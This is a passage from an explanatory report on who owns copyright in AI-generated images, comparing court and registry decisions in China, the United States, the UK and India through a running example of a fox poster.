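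If courts applied that second reading strictly, Li's claim would be in doubt too, because he got an image of a different woman by changing only the seed and keeping the same prompt and settings. A more convincing distinction between the cases is that Li went on to revise and Feng didn't. The defendants in Feng's case modified their design over several rounds, so they had arguably done more of what the court was looking for than she had.

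### The cat pendant

The next case was about proof. *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, by the lawyer Aaron Wininger in China IP Law Update, describes a decision that the court announced on 16 September 2025, after an appeal court had upheld it. Zhou, a content creator, claimed copyright in a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant". Zhou had shared it in a group chat while working with a technology company, which later used it in its advertising. The company replied that both sides had worked on the materials and the prompts.

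The court held that anyone who claims copyright in an AI-generated picture must explain, with evidence, their creative thinking, the commands they entered, and how they selected and modified the results. Zhou had no records from the time the picture was made and lost.

One of the court's judges, Wang Yanjie, presented this as the ordinary rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it. In practice, the rule is harder for a prompter to meet than for a painter. A painting is itself evidence of the painter's choices, because the painter made every line. An AI picture can look the same whether it took one prompt or two hundred, so a court that cares about the process needs another record of it. Wang listed prompts, sketches, successive versions, and notes of what the creator selected and changed as helpful evidence. The judge also advised creators to make a habit of "leaving traces of the process"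 and urged the industry to make generation easier to trace.

People who did the creative work but didn't think to keep a record of it will sometimes lose under this rule. The alternative is to take claimants at their word, which is risky because anyone can invent a plausible list of prompts after a dispute begins.

### Records that claimants rebuild afterwards

Zhou used the same software to make a reconstruction during the lawsuit, but the court rejected it as an "after-the-fact simulation". Yet less than two years earlier, the same court had accepted Li's video, which was also a reconstruction.

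Li reproduced the disputed picture by entering the exact prompts, settings and seeds. Li also had the original file and a dated post, and Liu offered no other account of how the picture was made. Zhou, however, no longer had the original prompts and used a software function that describes a picture in words. Anyone with a copy of the cat pendant, including the defendant, could have obtained the same description. Linklaters' *China*, a commentary by the law firm, adds that the court found Zhou's new attempts neither consistent nor comparable with the original process.

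Feng falls in between, with the original prompts but no matching picture. So the courts have accepted a rerun of recorded inputs when it reproduces the disputed picture, and have given little or no weight to weaker evidence.

Reproducing a picture exactly from the same inputs proves only that those inputs lead to it. If a service shows its users' prompts publicly, as Midjourney did with the prompts in the Shanghai case below, a stranger may be able to rerun them too. Dated evidence, such as a log from the service or an early post, is therefore valuable.

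The emphasis on reruns also favours some tools over others. Li ran the software himself and controlled the seed. Someone who uses a hosted service may not have noted the seed, or may find that it no longer works. Two people could make the same creative choices and get different results in court because one of them used a service that had since changed. Records made during the work avoid this problem, so courts have good reason to treat a rerun as one kind of evidence among several.

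### Prompts as works in their own right

On 6 November 2025, the Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court decided a case about prompts. A company from Chengdu had written six sets of English prompts for Midjourney in 2022. Each described a jewel-coloured creature or plant, such as a lapis lazuli butterfly or an amethyst tree, drawn on papyrus in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), the company found nearly identical pictures on the defendants' Xiaohongshu account, and found that another Midjourney account had entered its prompts word for word. It sued over the prompts, which it compared to film scripts.

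The company lost on every point. Its prompts were not original, because they were strings of common artistic terms without grammar or narrative, and they were ideas rather than expression. The company also had not proved that the defendants controlled the other Midjourney account.

The court left open whether some prompts could be protected. In the passages translated in *Copyright in AI Prompts* (Sookman, 2026), the judges give the example of a user who writes a line of real literary quality, "Suddenly, like a spring breeze overnight, thousands of pear trees blossomed", and asks a model to continue from it. The line comes from a famous Tang dynasty poem, so this user would be quoting. But the judges feared that protecting short strings of keywords would let people own ordinary language and put other users at risk of infringement for typing similar words.

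Sookman doubts that other countries would require so much linguistic structure. In Anglo-Canadian law, a literary work need only express thought in print or writing. The court also did not consider whether the six sets together were a protectable compilation.

The court did not decide whether the pictures themselves had copyright, but its remark that a user's input must be "creative, not merely laborious" matters for pictures. Spending a long time on revisions doesn't help if the user only shuffles generic prompts or combines common style words. Much of Li's prompt consisted of such words, including "HD" and "cinematic".

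The second remark is harder to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*. The Shanghai judges said that a prompt expresses the idea of what kind of painting the user wants, and that only the particular lines and colours depicting the butterfly, or the mood the painting conveys, could be expression. In *Li v. Liu* the model had drawn the lines and colours. On the Shanghai judges' reasoning, then, the user supplied the idea and the model supplied the expression, which is almost exactly the American argument. A defender of *Li v. Liu* can answer that authorship of the picture came from the whole process of prompting, judging and revising, even if no single prompt would be a work, but this defence covers only users who revised.

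### One test or several

Commentators interpret these cases differently. The lawyers Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, see a fairly liberal period in 2023 and 2024, followed by a stricter one focused on evidence. Technology's Legal Edge argues that the principle has stayed the same, and that Feng lost because she had not revised anything. index.vn's *User or AI as the author* says that courts are reaching different conclusions.

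The Beijing decisions are best read as one test applied to different evidence. On 10 September 2025, six days before announcing the cat pendant decision, the Beijing Internet Court published a collection of its typical AI cases, *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), with *Li v. Liu* first, so it evidently did not think it was abandoning that ruling. In practice, though, the threshold has risen. In 2023 the court was ready to find personal expression in the absence of evidence to the contrary, but by 2025 a claimant without records lost.

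The Zhangjiagang court's treatment of randomness and the Shanghai court's line between idea and expression are reasons to doubt the principle itself, not only to demand stricter proof. A later court could build on them, because earlier judgments inform Chinese courts but do not bind them.

Claimants can still win when the human contribution is plain. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* reports a criminal case over AI-generated short dramas, in which a Guangzhou court gave two people suspended prison sentences of eight months for recording and reselling more than 1,700 works. The defence argued that the dramas were automatic output and therefore unprotected. The court found them original because the makers had supplied scripts and plot outlines as well as detailed prompts. Scripts are already expression before anyone uses a model, so the verdict gives little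 guidance on people who supply only prompts.

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, most of them on subjects other than copyright, including liability. According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright at all, because opinions had differed sharply during drafting and it wanted more experience from the lower courts. Those courts are still experimenting. Five days before the provisions were issued, MLex's *Chinese court sets layered originality test for AI copyright protection* (2026) reported that another court had worked out a structured test for how much human creativity is enough.

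### The revised fox poster in China and the United States

Version (a) of the poster, the single short prompt, fails in both countries. Feng's case was almost the same as the designer's.

The U.S. Copyright Office would not treat the designer of version (b) as its author despite the 200 revisions, but a Chinese court that followed *Li v. Liu* probably would, since Li was recognized as an author after only three rounds of changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Diverging International Approaches to the Copyrightability and Authorship of AI-created Works* (2024) concludes that American law would probably not have protected Li's picture.

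The designer would have to produce records, though. Allen would probably have lost in Beijing too, because he refused to show his prompts and the cat pendant decision requires claimants to disclose them. In the United States, he might not succeed even if he produced the same records.

The content of the revisions matters in China too. If each new picture followed the designer's request, the logs would show choices and their effects. But if the rest of the poster also changed at every attempt, a Chinese court would have two reasons to doubt the designer's authorship. The Zhangjiagang court treated such variation as a sign that no author was in charge, and the Shanghai court gave no credit for labour alone. Under *Li v. Liu*, however, the designer's judgment about which picture to keep is part of the creative process, so a designer who had little control over 200 rounds of revision and then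 chose well might still win.

Even where Chinese law protects the poster, the extent of that protection is not yet settled. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to separate Allen's edits from Midjourney's part of the picture, but the Beijing court gave Li the copyright in his whole picture, including lines and colours he had left to the model. Nobody had to argue about those parts separately, because Liu used the picture itself. If a rival copied only the embroidery on the fox's coat, which the model added without the designer asking for it, a Chinese court would have to decide whose expression it was.

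## Choosing, arranging and editing what the model produces

The U.S. Copyright Office would probably say that nobody owns the embroidery, because the Office registers only what a person contributed. Much of that contribution can come after the model has produced something, since few people publish the first output they get. They pick one of several, arrange several into a larger work, alter an output by hand, or mark part of an output and have the model regenerate it. These four acts have different legal results, though people often call them all curation.

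### Picking one output

In the United States, choosing an output gives the user no rights in it. Some commenters told the Copyright Office that users exercise creative judgment when they decide to accept a result, an argument known as authorship by adoption. The Office answered that choosing among outputs the user doesn't control is more like curating a "living garden" than splattering paint. "Living garden" comes from *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), in which a federal appeals court denied copyright to a wildflower display in a city park.

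Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the Office a simpler comparison. Someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, may find exactly that in a gallery, but this doesn't make them its author. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo had explained in a 2019 article that if people could become authors by approving a finished work they had no part in forming, copyright would in effect protect ideas, because their only contribution would be the idea of what they wanted.

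Photographers' copyright doesn't depend on choosing the best frame, so the usual comparison with photography doesn't show that choosing a model's output makes someone its author. Picking one portrait from hundreds of frames takes skill, but photographers also own the copyright in the frames they reject, because they decided where to stand and when to press the button for each one. If authorship of a model's images depended on choosing them, the 199 foxes that the designer in version (c) passed over would have no author, and a stranger who opened the folder and picked the ninth one would become its author.

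Found objects are a better example for the other side, because the artist only chooses them. Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal to an exhibition in 1917, and museums now treat it as a landmark of modern sculpture. But choosing it gave him no right to stop others from making urinals of that shape. Copyright covers an object's form, and calling the object art does not give anyone ownership of that form. The Illusion of More makes roughly this point when it compares adoption to claiming copyright in a work one finds rather than creates.

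Choosing one of 200 pictures also determines less about the image than it may seem, because eight yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any one of them. The fox's stance, the folds of the coat and the spacing of the birches involve far more decisions, all of which the model had made before the designer looked.

### Arranging several outputs

Under American law, a person who creatively selects and arranges many pieces of existing material can own the selection and arrangement without owning the material, as with an anthology of old poems.

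The Copyright Office applied this rule to the AI images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page graphic novel by Kris Kashtanova. The Office first registered the book on 15 September 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023), but later reopened the matter because Kashtanova had made the pictures with Midjourney. Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) reports that Kashtanova claimed to have used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts and to have edited some of the images. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*, Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was only a tool or, failing that, that the book was a compilation.

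The second argument succeeded. On 21 February 2023 the Office decided to replace the registration with a narrower one, which covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and the AI artwork, but not the individual Midjourney images. It found that Kashtanova had made creative choices in selecting the images and placing them on each page.

So a publisher who reprinted the book would infringe, but a company that put one picture of Zarya on a T-shirt probably wouldn't, unless it also copied some of the text. This is a significant limitation for a comic, because much of its income can come from the characters.

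The Office also generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements, because it considers so small a selection trivial, but it has not said how many are enough. The law review article *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026) makes a broader criticism, that the authorities were open to registering AI-assisted works with enough human input but never said how much was enough.

### Altering an output by hand

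When a person edits an AI picture in Photoshop or rewrites a chatbot's draft, copyright can cover only their changes, and only if those are creative enough. The Copyright Office compares this to a derivative work, such as a new arrangement of a folk song, whose arranger owns only what they added. The comparison isn't exact, because a derivative work has to be based on an earlier work of authorship, and a purely AI-generated picture isn't one. But the result is the same, so anyone who gets hold of the unedited output may use it.

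Jason Allen gave up copyright protection for his own contribution when he refused to disclaim the Midjourney image. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in a January 2026 filing that it asks for the same short disclaimer when a work contains public-domain material or someone else's drawing. By then it had registered thousands of works made with AI. South Korea's official 2023 guide likewise limits copyright to the part a person changed.

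The value of registering only a person's edits depends on the edits. A registration limited to Allen's small fixes would have left a rival free to use nearly everything people admired in the picture.

The human contribution can also come first. Kashtanova later drew a mask-like face with roses by hand and gave the drawing to an image model with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, in March 2023. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office could still see the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and buds in the output. Kashtanova disclaimed what the model had added, including the lighting and the three-dimensional lips. The protection therefore covers the drawing as it appears in the finished picture, and possibly the way the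 drawn and generated parts fit together.

The Office refused to register *Suryast*, which the applicant made by using a painting app to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph. The Office's Review Board upheld the refusal in December 2023, and the Office later explained that, unlike *Rose Enigma*, the output did not clearly show the work the applicant had put in. Putting one's own work into the model is therefore not enough if that work is not clear in the output.

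### Regenerating chosen regions

Inpainting falls between prompting and editing, because the user decides where something changes but the model draws the change.

Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the image-software company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* to find out how the Office would treat it. He started with an AI-generated image of a face made of stained-glass fragments, then repeatedly chose a region to regenerate and picked from the options. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports roughly 35 edits. Invoke says it claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the regenerated parts, not the parts themselves.

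The Office refused the application in August 2024 but reversed its decision and registered the picture on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report on prompts. Patry (2025) observed in *Cheese and AI* that the first and last versions don't look very different, and that Keirsey took only ten minutes to get from one to the other. Keirsey's ten minutes of work succeeded where Allen's 624 prompts failed, which shows how much the outcome depends on the type of act.

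*AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, called it artificial to distinguish ordinary prompts from prompts for a region of an image. It accepted that inpainting gives more direct control, but argued that the only question should be whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. An earlier post, *Copyright Office report on authorship AI* (2025), similarly objected that nobody can separate selecting and editing from repeated prompting.

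The distinction is justified because Keirsey's decisions accumulated, not because he used a mask. When he regenerated the forehead, he kept the mouth he had already accepted, so the final picture combined about 35 of his decisions in relation to each other. Allen got a whole new picture with each new prompt, so his approval of the previous one counted for little. Each of Keirsey's choices was only a pick from a few outputs, which the Office gives no weight on its own, but he chose how the many picks were arranged in the final picture.

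The blog is right about newer tools, however. If a model can follow "make the coat longer" and leave everything else unchanged, a user who types 35 such requests has accumulated decisions in the same way, without drawing a mask. The Office's report credits tools that let users control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements", and it is hard to explain why a typed request that gives the same control should count for less than a brush.

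Keirsey's registration protects the picture as a composite, so he could object if somebody copied all of it, but probably not if they copied only one regenerated eye.

### Changshu and Genoa

Chinese courts have not divided pictures into parts in this way. In the Changshu case, which the court announced on 7 March 2025, a person surnamed Lin had used Midjourney to make a picture of half a heart standing on water in front of a city, with its reflection forming the other half. SCL's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) reports that Lin revised the image in Midjourney and refined it in Photoshop. A maker of inflatable models and a property company posted very similar pictures, then built a real half-heart at one of the property company's developments.

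The court noted that Midjourney lets users change their prompts and the details of an output, and held that Lin's prompt and later modifications reflected Lin's own choices. It treated the whole two-dimensional image as Lin's work, ordered the inflatables company to apologise publicly for three days, and awarded Lin 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 US dollars). Neither side appealed. In the United States, Lin would have had to identify which parts came from Photoshop, and might have held copyright in very little else.

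But the Changshu court also refused to stop the installation. Many earlier works had used a half-heart on water, and the court treated that as an idea anyone could use. So although Lin owned the copyright in the whole picture, Lin had no claim against the installation, which was its most conspicuous use.

A court in Genoa, Italy, considered a case with much less human input. "Italian Brainrot" is a cast of AI-generated meme creatures with mock-Italian names, among them Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden figure with a bat. Two creators and a French rights company asked the court to stop a line of trading cards and other products. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), a newsletter article based on press reports of the order, says that the judge refused the request on 6 November 2026. The main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session containing six prompts, plus a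 seventh whose result the user discarded. The session had lasted about 14 minutes, which the order rounded to "only 15 minutes".

Since 2025, Italian copyright law has expressly protected works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The judge found that the session did not show such work. Dosi (2026) reports in *Tung Tung Tung Sahur, il tribunale di Genova respinge i creator* that the decision is provisional and a claim for unfair competition is still open, but the cards stay on sale for now.

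Keirsey could point to particular decisions in the finished picture and claimed nothing more, whereas the Genoa claimants wanted control of a whole character on the strength of a short conversation. The fifteen minutes can't be the real objection to their claim, since Keirsey needed ten. They also had a problem of proof, much like the claimant in the cat pendant case. Coraggio (2026) concludes in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* that creators must be able to prove their authorship.

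### The picked poster and the planned poster

In version (c), the designer writes one prompt, gets 200 pictures of a fox and picks one. Under American law, the designer owns no copyright in that picture. If the designer instead chose twelve and arranged them in a calendar that followed the fox through the year, the arrangement would probably qualify for copyright, although anybody could still copy the individual pictures.

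A Chinese court might hesitate longer. Under *Li v. Liu*, choosing which result to keep carries some weight, and unlike Feng, the designer did at least choose. But the designer revised nothing, so the case would be weak, relying almost entirely on taste.

The designer's claim is much stronger everywhere in version (d), where the designer has a plan and regenerates regions until the fox, the buttons and the birches match it. In the United States, this is close to *American Cheese* if the designer changed more than two or three regions and chose them creatively. A rival who reprinted the poster would infringe, but one who cut out the fox and sold it on mugs probably would not, because the model drew the fox. In China, the designer could expect to own the whole picture, though a rival could still make a new picture from the same idea.

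The plan has little effect on the American result because it consists of ideas, and somebody who improvised the same changes would get the same protection. But if the designer had used a pencil sketch of it as the starting image, and the fox's outline and backward glance were still visible in the final poster, the designer would own those too and would have a claim over the mugs.

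## Making the arrangements: the British rule for computer-generated works

Under British law, by contrast, the designer might own even the poster in version (a), made with one short prompt. Under section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Section 178 defines a computer-generated work as one a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author".

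A court would first ask whether anybody is the author in the ordinary sense. If so, section 9(3) does not apply. If not, the court would identify who made the arrangements for creating the work and treat that person as the author, even though they are not one in the ordinary sense.

Section 9(3) is an attribution rule, which treats someone as the author because of their role in bringing a work about, whether or not they shaped its form. Somebody who organised everything but decided nothing about a picture's appearance could still qualify, whereas American and Chinese officials look for a person's decisions in the picture. Stephen Thaler lost in the United States because he said that no human had made his picture, but in Britain that statement would have been the first step towards claiming copyright in it.

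Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts only 50 years from the work's creation, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while ordinary copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The kind of work therefore matters even if the same person owns the copyright either way. If a designer makes a poster in 2026 and dies in 2066, an ordinary copyright runs until 2136 and a computer-generated one until 2076.

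Lord Young, the minister responsible for the 1988 bill, told Parliament that it was the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems "with confidence". The government had in mind statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning. Such works were expensive to produce, and it was unclear whether copyright covered them.

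### The pool game

The main case on the rule is *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors*. Nova sold an arcade pool game called *Pocket Money* and sued over two rival games. Kitchin (2006), the High Court judge, described how the player turned a knob to aim the cue and pressed a button to set the power of the shot. The program picked images from its memory and combined them into successive frames, so that the cue and balls seemed to move. David Jones, a director of Nova, had designed the graphics and written the software.

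Kitchin held that each frame was an artistic work, which either Jones or his program had created. If the program had created it, section 9(3) made Jones the author, because he had devised the look of the game's elements and the rules for generating each frame, and had written the program. The player also affected what appeared on the screen, but Kitchin found that the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had made none of the arrangements for creating the frames.

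Nova lost anyway, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in March 2007 because copyright does not protect the general ideas behind a game, according to the legal news service Out-Law (2007).

The case is a weak guide to generative models. Kitchin did not have to decide whether the frames had a human author, and they probably did, since Jones had designed everything in them. Kitchin's reasons for excluding the player also mix two tests. Whether a person's input is artistic matters in identifying an ordinary author, but under section 9(3) the only question is who made the arrangements.

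### How a work without an author can be original

Computer-generated works must be original, like any other literary or artistic work. When Kitchin decided *Nova*, English courts asked whether the maker had used enough skill and labour. In 2009 the Court of Justice of the European Union replaced that test with a stricter one, which English courts still follow after Brexit, as Dorsey & Whitney's *What Makes an AI Generated Work “Original”?* (2025) explains. As Arnold summarised the new test in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), the author must make free and creative choices that give the work a "personal touch". Work dictated by technical constraints does not qualify.

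Section 9(3) is very hard to apply because the work has to show its author's creative choices, but the section covers only works that have no human author. The person who made the arrangements need not have made any creative choices, and nobody in these cases has argued that a computer has a personal touch.

*THJ v Sheridan* might have resolved this, but did not. Andrew Mitchell had written a program that turns market data into charts for people who trade options, a type of financial contract. Daniel Sheridan used it in his teaching business, and after the two fell out, Mitchell's company sued him for continuing to show the charts. Each man claimed to be the author under section 9(3), Mitchell because he had written the program and Sheridan because he had chosen which option to plot and over what period. The trial judge accepted that a screenshot was the joint product of user and program,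 but attributed it mainly to Mitchell's algorithms. By the appeal, Sheridan no longer disputed that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original.

Arnold held that the charts were original. Mitchell took components from another company's library, but he decided where to put them and chose the fonts and colours. The charts showed little creativity, so only a close copy would infringe. On this reasoning, Mitchell was an ordinary author, and there was no need to apply section 9(3) to the charts.

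A court that did face a work with no author could decide that no such work can be original, which would make section 9(3) useless. The government thinks a court is unlikely to decide this, because Parliament clearly meant the section to do something. Another option would be to ask whether the picture would be original if a person had drawn it. The fox in the red coat would easily pass that test, but so would nearly everything an image model produces.

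A court could instead keep the old test of skill and labour for computer-generated works alone. Arnold wrote that courts must follow the European reading "so far as possible", which may leave some room where that reading would make a section pointless. But typing "a fox in a red coat" takes hardly any skill or labour. The provider's engineers put in far more, so this option could take the copyright away from the user.

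### User or provider

The two cases favoured the person who wrote the software, but the UK government says that with a general-purpose system the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt. No court has tested that view. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the best-known English case on an image model, was about infringement rather than authorship. There are reasonable arguments for treating either person as the author.

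| | For the user | For the provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting the work** | The user decides that this particular picture should exist. | The provider builds the system, without which no prompt would produce anything. |
| **Shaping it** | A prompt names the subject and can set the style, which goes beyond turning a knob in an arcade. | The provider's training determines most of what the prompt leaves open, as Jones's program determined the look of the game. |
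| **Knowing about it** | The user sees the picture and decides whether to keep it. | The provider often has no idea what the picture shows, but Jones did not watch every game either. |
| **Purpose of the rule** | Businesses that use AI may want rights in what they make with it. | Parliament wanted to encourage investment in AI systems, and the provider makes most of that investment. |

The user has a better case than the model's provider. Jones designed the cue, the balls and the rules that combined them into each frame of *Pocket Money*. The provider of an image model does not design the things that appear in the model's pictures. It wrote the training software, but the network learned how a fox looks from other people's pictures. If building the system were enough, a few companies would own billions of pictures that they have never seen and may not want. OpenAI told the government that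 it does not claim copyright in outputs.

Joint authorship is possible in principle, and Sheridan had argued in the alternative that he was a co-owner of the charts. The word "necessary" seems to support it, since the provider's work and the user's are both necessary for the picture. But it is hard to decide which necessary contributors to exclude. Li, the claimant in the Beijing case, used an add-on model trained by a stranger, without which his picture would have been different. Co-owners in Britain also generally need each other's consent to license a work, so a designer might need the provider's permission to sell a poster.

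Some of the hardest cases involve people who only organise the work. Suppose a client pays for the image service, writes the prompt and emails it to a designer, who pastes it in. The client made most of the arrangements, even though the designer generated the image.

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, raises the same problem. An advertising firm might tell an agent to run a winter campaign, and the agent might decide by itself to order a picture of a fox. Under a test of creative control, the picture would have no author, whereas under section 9(3) the author would fairly naturally be the advertising firm. The law firm Proskauer considers outputs made without meaningful human direction the open question in this area, and complains that the government's report leaves it unanswered.

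### The proposal to repeal the rule

In that report, published on 18 March 2026, the UK government proposed removing the protection. It had asked about the rule in a wider consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses. The options were to keep, clarify or abolish the rule, and the government said it would abolish it unless the responses showed enough evidence of benefits.

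Fewer than half of the respondents answered these questions. In the online survey, 78% of those who did were against keeping the current protection. Many feared that computer-generated works would flood the market and compete with human artists. On a separate question, 87% of those who answered thought the law needed to be clearer. Some respondents suggested a shorter term, generally between 2 and 10 years, or a share of the rights for the creators whose work had trained the model.

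These percentages don't represent public opinion, because most responses to the consultation reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many individuals used template letters. However, of the roughly one third of respondents who said how abolition would affect their own organisation, 41% expected a negative effect. The most common written explanation was that abolition would cause confusion and that reform might be better.

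The government relied more on the lack of evidence that anybody uses the rule or that it has much economic effect. This point is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because British copyright arises automatically, with no register, and nobody has to mention section 9(3) until there is a dispute. A company that relied on it to get a copied picture taken down would probably leave no public record. Still, businesses could have described such uses in the consultation, and hardly any did. The government added that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without such a rule. It also doubted that people still need an incentive to produce pictures that cost almost nothing to make.

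An earlier consultation had reached the opposite result on similarly thin evidence. It asked whether the rule struck the right balance, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022). The government then left the rule unchanged because there was no evidence that it was harmful, as the MP Mims Davies explained on a page for constituents. By 2026, its supporters had to show that it was useful.

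Scholars disagree about it too. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) uses the history of how lobbyists and drafters produced the section to argue for abolishing it. *Submission* (2025), sent to the consultation, proposes extending the section to cover generative AI expressly, arguing that such systems are more than tools but not fully creative.

Section 9(3) remains in force because the government has not carried out its proposal. Its report says that it will keep monitoring the rule's use, and that the rule should go if no evidence of its value appears. The ministerial statement of the same day, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), does not include computer-generated works among its four areas for the next phase of work. In May the government said it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to Berry Smith's *Report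 on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026). On 13 October the chair of the parliamentary committee that covers the creative industries was still asking which minister was in charge of AI and copyright, in a letter published as *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026). India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have rules similar to section 9(3), also largely untested.

### What would be left

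Without section 9(3), the designer would have to be an author in the ordinary sense, by making free and creative choices that show in the poster. The government says AI-assisted works would keep their protection, but its examples are a photograph that the photographer edits with an AI tool and a text that a writer edits with an AI assistant. In both, a person made the work before using AI on it, so the examples don't help someone who only wrote prompts.

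Version (d), the planned poster, would probably pass, since choosing and placing its parts resembles what Mitchell did with his library components. Version (a) would almost certainly fail. Versions (b) and (c), the 200 revisions and the pick from 200 images, would raise questions already being argued in the United States and China. At present a British designer whose choices are too thin can fall back on section 9(3). Repeal would remove that option, and whether the designer owned anything would then depend on whether the work counted as AI-assisted or AI-generated.

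Even if the rule were abolished, British law would still protect sound recordings and films, whether or not anybody was creative in making them, and the government intends this protection to go on covering AI-generated music and video. The rights go to the producer, whom the 1988 Act defines as the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for making the recording or film. Courts would therefore still have to decide whether the user or the provider made the arrangements for a song or a video clip.

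Ownership could, oddly, depend on whether the designer in version (a) asked for a still picture or a video. Nobody would own the still, but if the same prompt produced a ten-second clip of the fox turning its head, the clip would have an owner, who could probably stop a rival from printing a frame of it as a poster. The rival could still draw the same fox by hand because, as Kitchin noted, an earlier court had held that only photographic copying infringes the copyright in a film.

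## Causing the work to be created: the Indian rule

India has a rule similar to Britain's section 9(3), and its Copyright Office has now had to apply it to a picture that, by the applicant's own account, no human composed. Section 2(d) of India's Copyright Act 1957 defines the author of each kind of work, such as the composer of a tune, the person who takes a photograph or the producer of a film. Under clause (vi), which Parliament added in 1994, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is "the person who causes the work to be created".

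An Indian court looks for whoever caused the work to be created, rather than whoever made the arrangements for it, as a British court does. The British rule applies only to works with no human author. The Indian clause has no such condition, so it could cover a picture made with a computer whether somebody steered it closely or nobody steered it at all.

### Thaler's picture in Delhi

Stephen Thaler, who failed in the American courts to have a machine recognised as an author, applied in 2022 to register the same picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, in India. He named an AI system called DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience") as its author and himself as the owner.

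The Copyright Office objected in July 2023 that DABUS was not a legal person. Thaler's lawyers asked to postpone a hearing set for March 2024, no new date followed for two years, and Thaler petitioned the Delhi High Court. In *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026), an order of 9 April, the court asked the Registrar of Copyrights to hear the case and preferably finish within eight weeks.

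The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, held three hearings and appointed a senior advocate, Rajeshwari Hariharan, as an independent adviser. On 31 August, Pandit rejected the application in a 190-paragraph decision, the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), but he accepted some of Thaler's arguments.

In paragraphs 13 to 20, Pandit took the facts from Thaler's description of DABUS. Thaler had trained its connected neural networks on photographs he took, on thesaurus entries and English sentences he had selected, and on short descriptions that linked the pictures to the words. DABUS then repeatedly disturbed its own internal activity, monitored which associations emerged, reinforced one that became strong enough, and converted it into an image. Nobody typed a prompt or intervened while the image formed.

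Most people who use an image model are in nearly the opposite position. They write a prompt, but somebody else chose all the training material.

### An original picture that nobody composed

Indian copyright requires a work to be original. In *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2008), India's Supreme Court asked for a minimal degree of creativity, more than mere labour but well short of novelty. The Copyright Office had told Thaler in May 2026 that this creativity must come from human intellectual effort, and that a neural network only completes statistical patterns. In the August order, Pandit decided otherwise, in five steps:

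1. The picture has a particular arrangement of colours, tones and forms. Thaler did not supply it in its final form, and it was not the inevitable reproduction of anything in the training material (paragraph 45).
2. Originality and authorship are separate questions. One concerns the work, and the other concerns the person the law credits with it, who need not have selected every element by hand (46).
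3. The process counts as a whole. If a person supplies and curates the inputs, then configures and starts a process that is more than trivial, the lack of human intervention at the last stage does not by itself defeat originality (47).
4. The composition therefore has the minimal creativity that *Eastern Book Company* requires, at least for the purposes of registration (48).
5. Pattern recognition describes how the system made the picture. It does not settle whether the picture is copied or commonplace (49).

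This avoids the puzzle in British law, where a work with no author must still show its author's creative choices. Pandit looked for creativity in the picture without asking whose creativity it was.

According to the order's own summary of Indian law in paragraph 41, expression must come independently from the author and show some skill, judgment and creative effort. But Thaler exercised no judgment over the final form. DABUS can't have supplied it either, because Pandit refused in paragraph 46 to treat the computer as the legal bearer of creativity. The picture therefore shows creativity that can't be attributed to either of them.

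Hariharan argued in response that Parliament created a category of computer-generated works, and that the category would have little practical content if every such work were denied copyright because no human shaped its final form. That argument is strong in Britain, where the category contains only works without a human author. It is weaker in India, where a court could require human creative choices and clause (vi) could still apply to people who made those choices through a computer.

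The third step might also be narrower than it looks. Thaler did supply, curate, configure and start. If a court treats those acts as conditions, someone who types six words into a commercial service may not meet them. If they only describe what Thaler happened to do, almost any output of an image model will be original unless it copies something.

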